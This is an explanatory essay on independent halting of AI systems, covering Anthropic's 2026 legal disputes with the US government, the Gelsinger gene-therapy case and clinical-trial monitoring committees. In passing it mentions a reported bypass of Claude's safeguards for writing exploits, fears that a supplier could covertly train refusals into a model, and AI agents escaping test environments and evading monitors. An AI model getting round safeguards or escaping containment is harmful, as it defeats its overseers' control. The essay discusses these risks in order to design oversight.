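Unlike Kokotajlo, who risked OpenAI equity that he had already earned and could have protected by signing a document, Coxon gave up equity that he would have earned only by staying. Anyone who resigns from a company that pays in shares does the same. People leave such jobs for many reasons, including exhaustion and better offers, so the lost money alone doesn't show how strongly he felt about the danger.

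Giving up money also doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Coxon had roughly the same information as many colleagues who stayed. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, but the fact that thousands stayed isn't strong evidence of safety either. They were waiting for shares, and some may be just as worried as he was but think they can do more good inside the company. Outsiders would learn more from an anonymous survey of the safety staff than from his departure or the staff's silence. A specific test result that alarmed him would be even more useful, because the evaluators now inside Anthropic could try to reproduce it.

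### The share sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its target range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, WGCU reported. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic. Most of the rest went to the founders, who each sold about 3.4 million shares, 1.4% of their holdings, for $280 million.

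Investors evidently weren't put off by the essay or the warnings about delays. They may not have expected Anthropic to act on them, or they may have thought a careful company would be worth more in the long run. The price is consistent with either explanation, but it shows that calling for a slowdown hadn't made the shares hard to sell. The call therefore looks less costly than it might have in September.

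On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he added that the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. (Anthropic was in court with the US government over restrictions on its products at the time.)

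Amodei's promise goes further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, because it doesn't depend on competitors. It also seems to conflict with the February policy, under which Anthropic wouldn't pause without a significant lead. If Amodei meant it literally, Anthropic could add it to the Responsible Scaling Policy and say what evidence would justify confidence. The embedded evaluators could then check whether the company had that evidence before it trained or released its next model.

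## The United States government and Anthropic, 2026: restrictions imposed during a dispute

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had been fighting the US government in court for eight months. The dispute began over a Pentagon contract. In February the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer.

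The February and March measures limited who could buy from Anthropic or do business with it. The June order was a halt decision because it took models off the market on safety grounds. Officials may have been right about the danger, but they were also in a dispute with the company, and a government has a reason to punish a company that publicly defies it.

### Two restrictions Anthropic would not drop

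Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon's version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks. In July 2025, it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

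That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The Pentagon replied that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If so, he had good reason to object, since a commander in combat can't wait for a company's approval.

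On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the Pentagon needs it. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, publicly refused on 26 February.

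The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban.

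The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both suits on 9 March, arguing in each that the government was punishing it for what it had said about AI safety.

### How a court infers retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Under the test Lin applied, the plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the action. The government can then win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech. As under California's test for employers, proving that it *could* have done so isn't enough.

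The government said Anthropic had merely refused a contract term. Lin held that Anthropic's public arguments about the limits of military AI were protected even though they arose from a negotiation. Nobody disputed that the measures would discourage others from speaking. The parties disagreed mainly about motive, for which a court normally has only indirect evidence.

Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to find. Hegseth first threatened the designation after weeks of press coverage, and the government acted on 27 February, the day after Amodei's public refusal. The second fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had already set the deadline for that day and might well have acted then even if Amodei had refused in private.

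Officials' own statements are better evidence, and in this case they were unusually frank. Michael's four-page memo of 2 March contains the government's entire case for the designation. He wrote that the danger had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is harder to dismiss as bluster than an angry post would be, because it was part of the risk assessment.

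The most revealing test of unequal treatment would be a comparison with another supplier that had quietly refused the same term and kept its good standing, but there was none, since Hegseth said the others had never raised these concerns. Lin instead compared the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic with its earlier treatment of the company, when it had accepted the same restrictions and cleared Anthropic for secret work. This comparison helps Anthropic somewhat, but the Pentagon's policy had changed in the meantime. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

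Departures from procedure can suggest that officials had already made up their minds. One of the two laws requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth said that none was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had looked for one. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The only analysis behind the designation came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had spent three months negotiating with Anthropic. Thompson considers this a plain conflict of interest, because Michael was judging the danger of a company that was refusing his own demands.

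On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. Lin thought nobody would do this with a company they genuinely suspected of sabotage.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before acting. The law in her case, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her rulings left the Pentagon free to buy its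 AI elsewhere.

### The government's case

The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without publicity. Amodei had been campaigning about AI safety for years, and officials had acted only when the company rejected a term they considered essential. They also kept negotiating after his public statements, which they said they would have had no reason to do if they were punishing him for speaking out. Lin saw the continued talks as a sign that officials meant to punish the company publicly and then make a deal. Either reading is possible, and without the memo and the posts, the government would have had a reasonable case.

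The government's safety argument was that nobody can fully inspect a model, so the Pentagon has to trust the company that trained it. A supplier with strong moral objections might train those objections into the next version without telling its customer. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or change critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. That is true regardless of Anthropic's character, but it applies to every AI supplier, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon designated only one.

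Courts also give the government much latitude on national security, because officials have intelligence and expertise that judges lack. A deferential court asks whether the officials' judgement was reasonable, not whether it was correct. In another 2026 case, the federal appeals court above Lin upheld an executive order affecting government unions, despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. The court concluded that the president would have issued the order anyway, because it had a legitimate security basis and contained no retaliatory language. Lin found that case different from the one before her.

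Deference mattered more in Anthropic's other lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

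On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied is broader than the one in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, and that the supplier's reasons are irrelevant.

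The different wording explains much of the split between the courts, but they also disagreed about whether the government was retaliating. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas concluded the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, not for its advocacy. He also found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that on the majority's reading a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

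The evidence for the risk was weaker than the phrase "fail to engage" suggests. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the Pentagon's version of Claude once it was running, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates, and it also cited tasks that Claude had refused. But the refusals that the government cited in the California case involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found it undisputed that the Pentagon tests and approves each new model before use.

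Those tests could resolve much of the factual question. If the Pentagon's version refuses lawful military tasks, the results should show how often and which ones. They would be weaker evidence about a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, which is the government's best argument for caution. Neither court needed to settle the factual question, and neither ruling establishes whether Claude can safely be part of a weapon. The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, and Lin decided that officials had not acted on a genuine fear.

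Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, although their companies could gain the business Anthropic lost. Their reasons may have included fear that the government would treat their employers the same way.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order is on hold. Contractors still can't use Claude in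 Pentagon work, because the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force.

### The June restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group.

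On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

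The stated reason for the restrictions was the risk of hacking. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the model's safeguards. It reportedly let people use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards, which may refer to the same discovery.

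Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to demand a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown consider this use of both powers new. Since 2009, the department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the customer never receives the code or technology. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

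On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5, and Anthropic began supplying the model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither he nor Anthropic named any conditions in the quoted statements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic repaired the safeguards or officials decided that the bypass was less serious than they had feared.

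### Whether the models posed the risk

The danger was plausible. If Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards, anyone who gets around the safeguards can use a model that Anthropic itself considered too risky to offer to everyone.

It is less clear how well the bypass worked. Anthropic called it narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support. But Anthropic had a reason to play the problem down, because it had announced its draft prospectus eleven days before the order. The company that reported the bypass may also have had interests of its own, which the public can't assess without knowing its name. A competitor would gain from the suspension, while a customer or a security firm might just have been alarmed.

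To measure how serious the bypass was, independent specialists could give Fable 5 a set of hacking tasks with and without it, and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. They could then spend the same effort trying to break the safeguards on a rival's model. If that model were just as easy to misuse, Fable 5 might still be dangerous, but there would be no reason to restrict it alone. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison.

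### Whether the measure fitted

A restriction on foreigners is an odd response to a broken safeguard. An American criminal can use the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic can presumably access the model without the bypass. A worldwide rule also doesn't match a legal power aimed at a few countries' military intelligence services, because it covers a Canadian law firm as well as a Russian spy.

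The department's best defence is urgency. If officials believed that hostile governments could use the bypass that week, they had to act with the powers they had, and export law deals with foreigners. The order had a wider effect than its wording required because Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from the rest. Officials who had asked the company beforehand would have known that they were in effect ordering a complete shutdown.

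The way the department eased the order fit the stated risk better than the order itself did. The department allowed Mythos 5 to return before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. That sequence makes sense if the department was worried about the bypass, because Anthropic can choose who gets Mythos 5, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depends on safeguards that had reportedly failed.

### Whether the dispute influenced it

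The kinds of evidence Lin used to assess the designation are also available for the June order, but no court appears to have ruled on whether that order was retaliation.

| Evidence | Pentagon's measures, February and March | Commerce restrictions, June |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The day after Amodei's public refusal, on a deadline set earlier | Three days after the release, with both lawsuits pending |
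| Officials' statements | Attacks on Anthropic's attitude and ideology | A stated hacking risk, then praise for joint work |
| Treatment of others | No other supplier had objected, according to Hegseth | Another developer staged its release at the government's request |
| Procedure | No recorded study of milder measures | A new use of export law, with little written explanation |

The June release explains the timing at least as well as the lawsuits do. A different department gave the order, it left Anthropic's other models alone, and it withdrew the restrictions in less than three weeks. Somebody who wanted to hurt the company could have done much more. On the other hand, the order applied to one company that the president had threatened with "the full power of the presidency" less than four months earlier. (Anthropic's prospectus later warned investors about political backlash.)

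The comparison with the other developer is the most useful, but it is incomplete. On 26 June that company said it had shown its new models to the government in advance and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group of partners. Anthropic was therefore not the only developer to face limits, but the other company accepted a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order after customers had built products on Fable 5. The difference could reflect hostility, or only that somebody found a bypass in a model that was already public. Officials' messages from 9 to 12 June would help show which, particularly any that mention the Pentagon dispute or discuss asking Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

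### What a halting authority should record

An authority in conflict with a developer can't expect people to take its word about the developer's models, but it can still make its decision believable by writing down certain things before it acts.

The record should describe the danger precisely enough for others to test. In June, that would have meant recording the steps of the bypass, the hacking tasks it made possible, and the name and commercial interests of whoever reported it. The record should also state what level of danger justifies a halt and how other developers' models compare. Ideally, the authority would have published that threshold before any dispute began. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that Commerce could still do something similar by defining the technical features of the models that concern it and applying the same rule to all developers.

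The authority should name the people who decided and keep its negotiators out of the assessment. Michael could have told the Pentagon's intelligence staff what he knew about Anthropic and left the judgement to them. Those making the judgement would also have to list the milder measures they considered and say why they rejected each one. For Fable 5, these might have included a few days to repair the safeguards or a temporary block on hacking tasks. The authority should also record which test result would end the restriction, so that officials can't prolong it to gain an advantage in the dispute or drop it as part of a deal.

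Some of this has to stay secret, since a published bypass would help hackers. The authority can give those details to the developer and to an inspector outside the dispute, and publish the rest with a date. The date matters because officials can think of better reasons later. Michael explained the Anthropic designation more fully in declarations of 17 and 24 March, but by then the company had sued, and the declarations don't show which of those reasons he had in mind on 2 March.

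## Clinical trials: giving the stopping decision to people without a stake

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, also assessed how dangerous the company was. Clinical trials have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies and researchers who test a treatment often stand to profit from it. They may lose money or damage their reputations by stopping a trial, even when volunteers could die if it continues. In many trials, a committee of people with no stake in the treatment now reviews the results as they come in and advises whether to stop.

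### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver can't process ammonia properly. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. In September 1999 he took part in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors infused a modified cold virus, carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, into the artery that supplies the liver. The trial tested safety by giving each group of volunteers a higher dose than the last, and the researchers didn't expect any of them to benefit. Gelsinger was the second person to receive the highest dose. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction to the virus.

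The trial grew out of the work of James Wilson, director of the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. Steinbrook writes in *The Gelsinger Case*, a chapter in a research ethics textbook, that Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of the company, and the university held 3.2%. Wilson was also the trial's sponsor, the person responsible for it, although the university says he had no part in recruiting or treating volunteers.

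In 1995, before the trial began, the university's conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. It let him keep his shares but required them to be nonvoting, and it barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. These conditions limited his influence over the company, but he still helped design the trial and analyse its results, and he would make money if the treatment worked.

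Volunteers read in the consent form that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome. Few consent forms disclosed such interests at the time. This one gave no amounts, though, and volunteers could not tell whether the money had affected anything the researchers did.

Some earlier volunteers had such abnormal liver tests that the trial's own protocol required the researchers to put the study on hold. They carried on and didn't immediately tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such trials. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working less well than the protocol required for entry.

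The researchers also failed to tell the FDA promptly that monkeys had developed liver failure and a clotting disorder after receiving the virus, and that some had died. Those monkeys had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose, and monkeys on his dose had only minor liver problems, so this failure is easier to defend than the decision to continue despite the volunteers' liver tests. The earlier volunteers' symptoms had passed, which may well have reassured the researchers, but the protocol set a limit so that nobody would have to rely on that kind of impression.

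The trial stopped when Gelsinger died. According to Halim's *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*, the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's gene-therapy trials on 21 January 2000. The researchers admitted some lapses but argued that these had not contributed to Gelsinger's death (The Pennsylvania Gazette, *Wilson's Explanation Rejected*). In its February 2002 *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* to Wilson, the FDA accused him of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated" federal rules.

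The Justice Department settled with the researchers and their institutions in 2005. Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) reproduces the announcement, in which the department alleges that side effects in earlier volunteers "should have resulted in termination" and that reports to the regulators misrepresented the findings. The university paid $517,496, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with human volunteers for at least five years. Nobody admitted the allegations. The settlement also required Wilson to write about what he had learned, which he did in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009).

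Several reforms followed. The FDA inspected gene-therapy researchers more often, and in 2004 it and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, opened a public database of gene-therapy trials. The university adopted a policy in 2003 that normally bars researchers from a clinical trial if they own shares in a private company that sponsors it, or more than $10,000 of shares in a public one. The policy allows exceptions in "compelling circumstances". The federal government issued guidance on financial interests in 2004 but didn't make it binding. In WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan said that medicine now handles conflicts of interest better. (Wilson's team had consulted him about the trial, so he has some reason to see progress since.)

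### Why nobody proved that the money mattered

Steinbrook found no evidence that the financial interests contributed to Gelsinger's death, and Wilson said that the supposed lure of money "played no role in any clinical decisions". But the sums were large. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due to receive stock worth about $13.5 million, although the stock's price later collapsed.

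To prove that the money mattered, somebody would have to show that the team would have paused the trial if Wilson had owned no shares. But the researchers had other reasons to continue. They hoped to save babies who would otherwise die of the severe form of the disease, and a successful trial would have built their reputations even if Genovo hadn't existed. Carelessness was also common in the field. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH and the FDA reminded gene-therapy researchers to report serious side effects, and the NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some of them about deaths before his. Presumably some of those researchers owned no shares in the companies whose treatments they were testing.

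Gelsinger's father, Paul, doesn't think the researchers were bad men. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he wrote that the conflicts of interest caused "a blindness" to the dangers in front of them. If he is right, the files may contain no evidence that financial interests affected decisions, because a researcher who has convinced himself that a liver result is harmless won't write that his shares influenced his judgment.

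The settlements also meant that no court heard the evidence. The family sued in September 2000 and settled two months later on undisclosed terms. In *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009), Paul Gelsinger asked the university and the FDA to release their records. He wrote that after ten years the public still didn't know whether the decision to give his son the virus had been "reasonable or reckless".

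An outside panel that the university appointed in 2000 concluded, without judging motive, that holding shares in such research "may be ill advised, even if, in reality, there is no practical effect whatsoever". A rule against such shares would have protected Wilson too. Steinbrook points out that once Wilson and the university had a financial interest, they couldn't effectively answer the charge that they had done the research for money. If people without shares had looked at the liver tests and let the trial continue, the decision might still have been wrong, but nobody could have blamed it on shares in Genovo.

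### How a data monitoring committee works

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review a trial's results while it is running and advise the sponsor whether to continue it. An advisory group proposed such committees to the NIH in 1967, arguing that people closely involved in a trial couldn't be fully objective about its early results.

The most recent official description of data monitoring committees is the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace guidance from 2006. The draft isn't yet final or in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an undated article for companies that run trials. Even final FDA guidance would only make recommendations. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't consent, but the FDA strongly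 recommends one whenever volunteers risk death or serious harm.

The sponsor usually appoints the monitoring committee's members, sometimes together with a steering committee that oversees the trial. Most are doctors who know the disease or have experience running trials, and at least one should be a statistician. For unusually dangerous trials, the FDA suggests adding an ethicist.

Apart from their fees, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also says people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable, because they have what it calls an intellectual conflict of interest. Bero and Grundy would disagree, since they don't count opinions as conflicts. The FDA warns that defining independence too rigidly can exclude the people who know most about the subject.

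The committee's members and the sponsor agree on a written charter before the committee looks at any results, and preferably before the first volunteer joins. The charter states which questions the committee should answer, when it will meet, which data it will see, what it may recommend, and which results would justify stopping the trial early. It also covers how to check members for conflicts of interest and who may attend each part of a meeting.

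In a typical trial, some volunteers get the new treatment and others, the control group, get a placebo or the usual treatment. While the trial runs, the sponsor and the doctors should see only combined figures, such as the total number of deaths. An independent statistician compares the two groups and presents the results to the committee in a closed session. The sponsor shouldn't see separate figures even if the groups' names are hidden, because if it saw 30 deaths in "group A" and 12 in "group B", it could easily guess which group had received its drug.

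This secrecy also protects the sponsor. A company that knew its drug was losing might change what the trial measures or which patients it admits, and even if it had a good reason, people would doubt its motives. If the company hasn't seen the comparison, it can change the plan without raising that suspicion.

After each meeting, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change, suspend or end the trial. It usually recommends continuing. A change might be a lower dose or a warning to the volunteers. The committee may recommend ending the trial because the treatment is harming people, because it clearly works, or because it has almost no chance of proving useful. The sponsor makes the final decision, but the committee keeps minutes, which the FDA can ask for once the trial is over. If a recommendation is based on unexpected serious harm, the sponsor also has to investigate whether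 it must report the harm to the FDA.

### Why the thresholds come first

Early results fluctuate, so someone who keeps checking them will eventually see an impressive difference that is due to luck. Statisticians divide the difference between the two groups by the size of difference that chance would typically produce, and call the result *z*. If a treatment does nothing, *z* falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally treat a value outside that range as evidence of a real effect. But if they check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as *z* leaves the range, a useless treatment has about a 14% chance of seeming to help or harm.

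The sponsor's financial interest makes this worse. A sponsor that could choose when to stop the trial would stop while its drug was ahead and continue while it was behind, hoping the results would improve. It could give a respectable reason each time. If the sponsor and the committee agree on the stopping thresholds before anyone has seen a result, the sponsor can't choose thresholds to suit its drug.

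The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used set of thresholds for stopping a trial early in 1979. The thresholds require overwhelming evidence at first and less as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks at the data, the threshold at look *k* is about 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

| Look | Share of planned data | *z* needed to stop | Chance of so large a *z* at that look if the treatment does nothing |
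|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The last threshold is only a little above 1.96, so the four earlier looks cost the trial very little.

Committees normally use a strict threshold like this when deciding whether a treatment works well enough to stop the trial. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm, since volunteers shouldn't have to keep taking a drug until its dangers are beyond doubt. A halt for harm is therefore more likely to be a false alarm, but that usually does less harm than letting a dangerous trial continue.

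### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used O'Brien and Fleming's method soon after they published it. Starting in 1978, the trial gave 3,837 people who had recently survived a heart attack either the drug propranolol or a placebo, to test whether the drug helped them live longer. Its monitoring board planned to look at the data seven times.

At the second look, *z* had already passed 1.96, so a board using the conventional test would have stopped the trial and declared success. But the threshold for that look was 3.86, and the board let the trial continue. By the sixth look, in October 1981, the threshold had fallen to 2.23 and *z* had reached 2.82, and the trial ended nine months early.

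In the published results, 138 of the 1,916 patients on propranolol had died (7.2%), compared with 188 of the 1,921 on placebo (9.8%). Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.9 percentage points in groups of this size, so the observed difference of 2.6 points gives a *z* of about 2.9. The board calculated 2.82 because it used an earlier count and took account of when patients died.

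While the board waited, patients on placebo went without a drug that turned out to save lives. But if it had stopped the trial at the second look, doctors would have had much less reason to trust the result. The trial illustrates the thresholds better than resistance to commercial pressure, because its sponsor was a US government institute that wasn't selling propranolol.

### Limits of the arrangement

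The sponsor usually chooses the committee's members, pays them, and can reject their advice. A member who hopes for more such work has a reason not to seem alarmist, even if she owns no shares in the sponsor. But a sponsor that continues a trial against a written recommendation takes a risk, because if more volunteers die, the minutes will show that it knew of the danger.

A committee also depends on what others report to it. If the government's allegations about the Pennsylvania trial are true, the researchers misrepresented their findings to several bodies that were supposed to oversee them. A data monitoring committee could have been misled in the same way unless it had received the liver tests directly from the laboratory.

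Stopping early can mislead doctors even when everybody is honest. After a fifth of the data, chance produces differences about 2.2 times as large as it does at the end, and O'Brien and Fleming's threshold for *z* is also about 2.2 times as high. The treatment must therefore look about five times as good as it would need to at the end (2.2 × 2.2 ≈ 5). If a 2-point fall in deaths would just be enough at the end, the trial could stop at this first look only if deaths had fallen by at least 10 points. If the drug's true effect is 3 points, a trial that stops there exaggerates it more than threefold. The thresholds make a useless drug unlikely to pass, but they don't correct this exaggeration.

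A trial that stops early also has less time to detect side effects that develop slowly. The sponsor may not mind, because a drug that appears to work can then go on sale sooner. So stopping a trial isn't always the cautious choice, and the committee has to resist pressure to stop as well as pressure to continue.

### What AI developers could copy

AI developers could adopt the membership rules with little change. A committee that decides on a training run or a release could exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer or a competitor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, so it has more power than a data monitoring committee, but outsiders don't know whether its members own shares. The rule against members with strong opinions would be harder to copy, because it could exclude many experts on advanced AI.

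A developer could also write a charter before each large training run, stating which test results would stop it and who would see them. Medicine's secrecy about results wouldn't work, because engineers have to see how a model behaves in order to repair it. But the testing team could send its results to the committee and the managers at the same time, so that the managers couldn't soften them first. (Embedded evaluators might do some of this work.)

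Most of the statistical thresholds for stopping clinical trials can't be applied to AI projects. They require a control group, but we can't observe what would have happened without the new model. They also require an agreed outcome, such as death, whereas AI developers measure danger indirectly with tests that they often replace. Finally, they require a planned end, because a point such as 40% of the data is defined only if the total is set in advance, but developers keep changing a model after its release and then train the next one.

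Some medical trials don't fit the model either. RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance* reports a medical technology trade association's complaint that the FDA's draft overlooks trials without control groups.

The FDA distinguishes between two kinds of harm in a way that is useful for AI. Some reactions are so rare without a drug that a single case can suggest the drug caused it. Some elderly volunteers would have heart attacks anyway, so only a comparison between groups can show whether a drug is causing more. An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment is like the rare reaction, because nobody needs a control group to know that the agent did it. A rise in computer crime after a model's release is more like the heart attacks, because without a comparison it would be very hard to say how much of the rise the model had caused.

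A set of tests with no escapes is much less informative than a single escape. If 300 independent tests produce no escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a million similar sessions would produce about 10,000 escapes. A committee therefore couldn't approve a model just because nothing had gone wrong in testing. It would also have to consider how much damage an escape could do and what else would contain it.

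A committee may also be too slow. The FDA doubts that one is practical for short trials, which may be over before it can meet. The agency suggests building pauses into such trials, for example before each increase in dose. An AI developer could similarly pause before training a larger model or giving an existing one access to more tools. But a committee of outsiders can't meet at short notice for every emergency, so staff would have to order urgent halts themselves.

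OpenAI's on-call teams already follow a stopping rule, the company's 30-minute rule. The Pennsylvania researchers had one too, but it failed because they applied it themselves and didn't promptly tell the regulator what had happened. If OpenAI's monitoring system sent each serious alarm to an outside committee as well as to its own staff, the committee would at least know when the staff had carried on despite an alarm.

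## How a review can judge the safety claim apart from the dispute

An outside committee that learns of an ignored safety warning still has to find out whether the warning was correct. The engineer who reported the problem may dislike the manager who ignored it, and the manager may earn a bonus if the project continues. The committee can have one group test the safety claim and another look into the quarrel.

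The procedure below combines proposals for auditing AI developers with practices from clinical trials and employment law. No developer appears to use all of it.

### Two reviews

A merits review needs a threshold that the developer wrote down before anybody complained, like the ones committees overseeing clinical trials use. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend setting thresholds in pairs. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, or the developer pauses. For example, a developer might decide that once agents can escape from a test environment in 1 of 1,000 sessions, its monitors must catch 99% of escapes within a minute.

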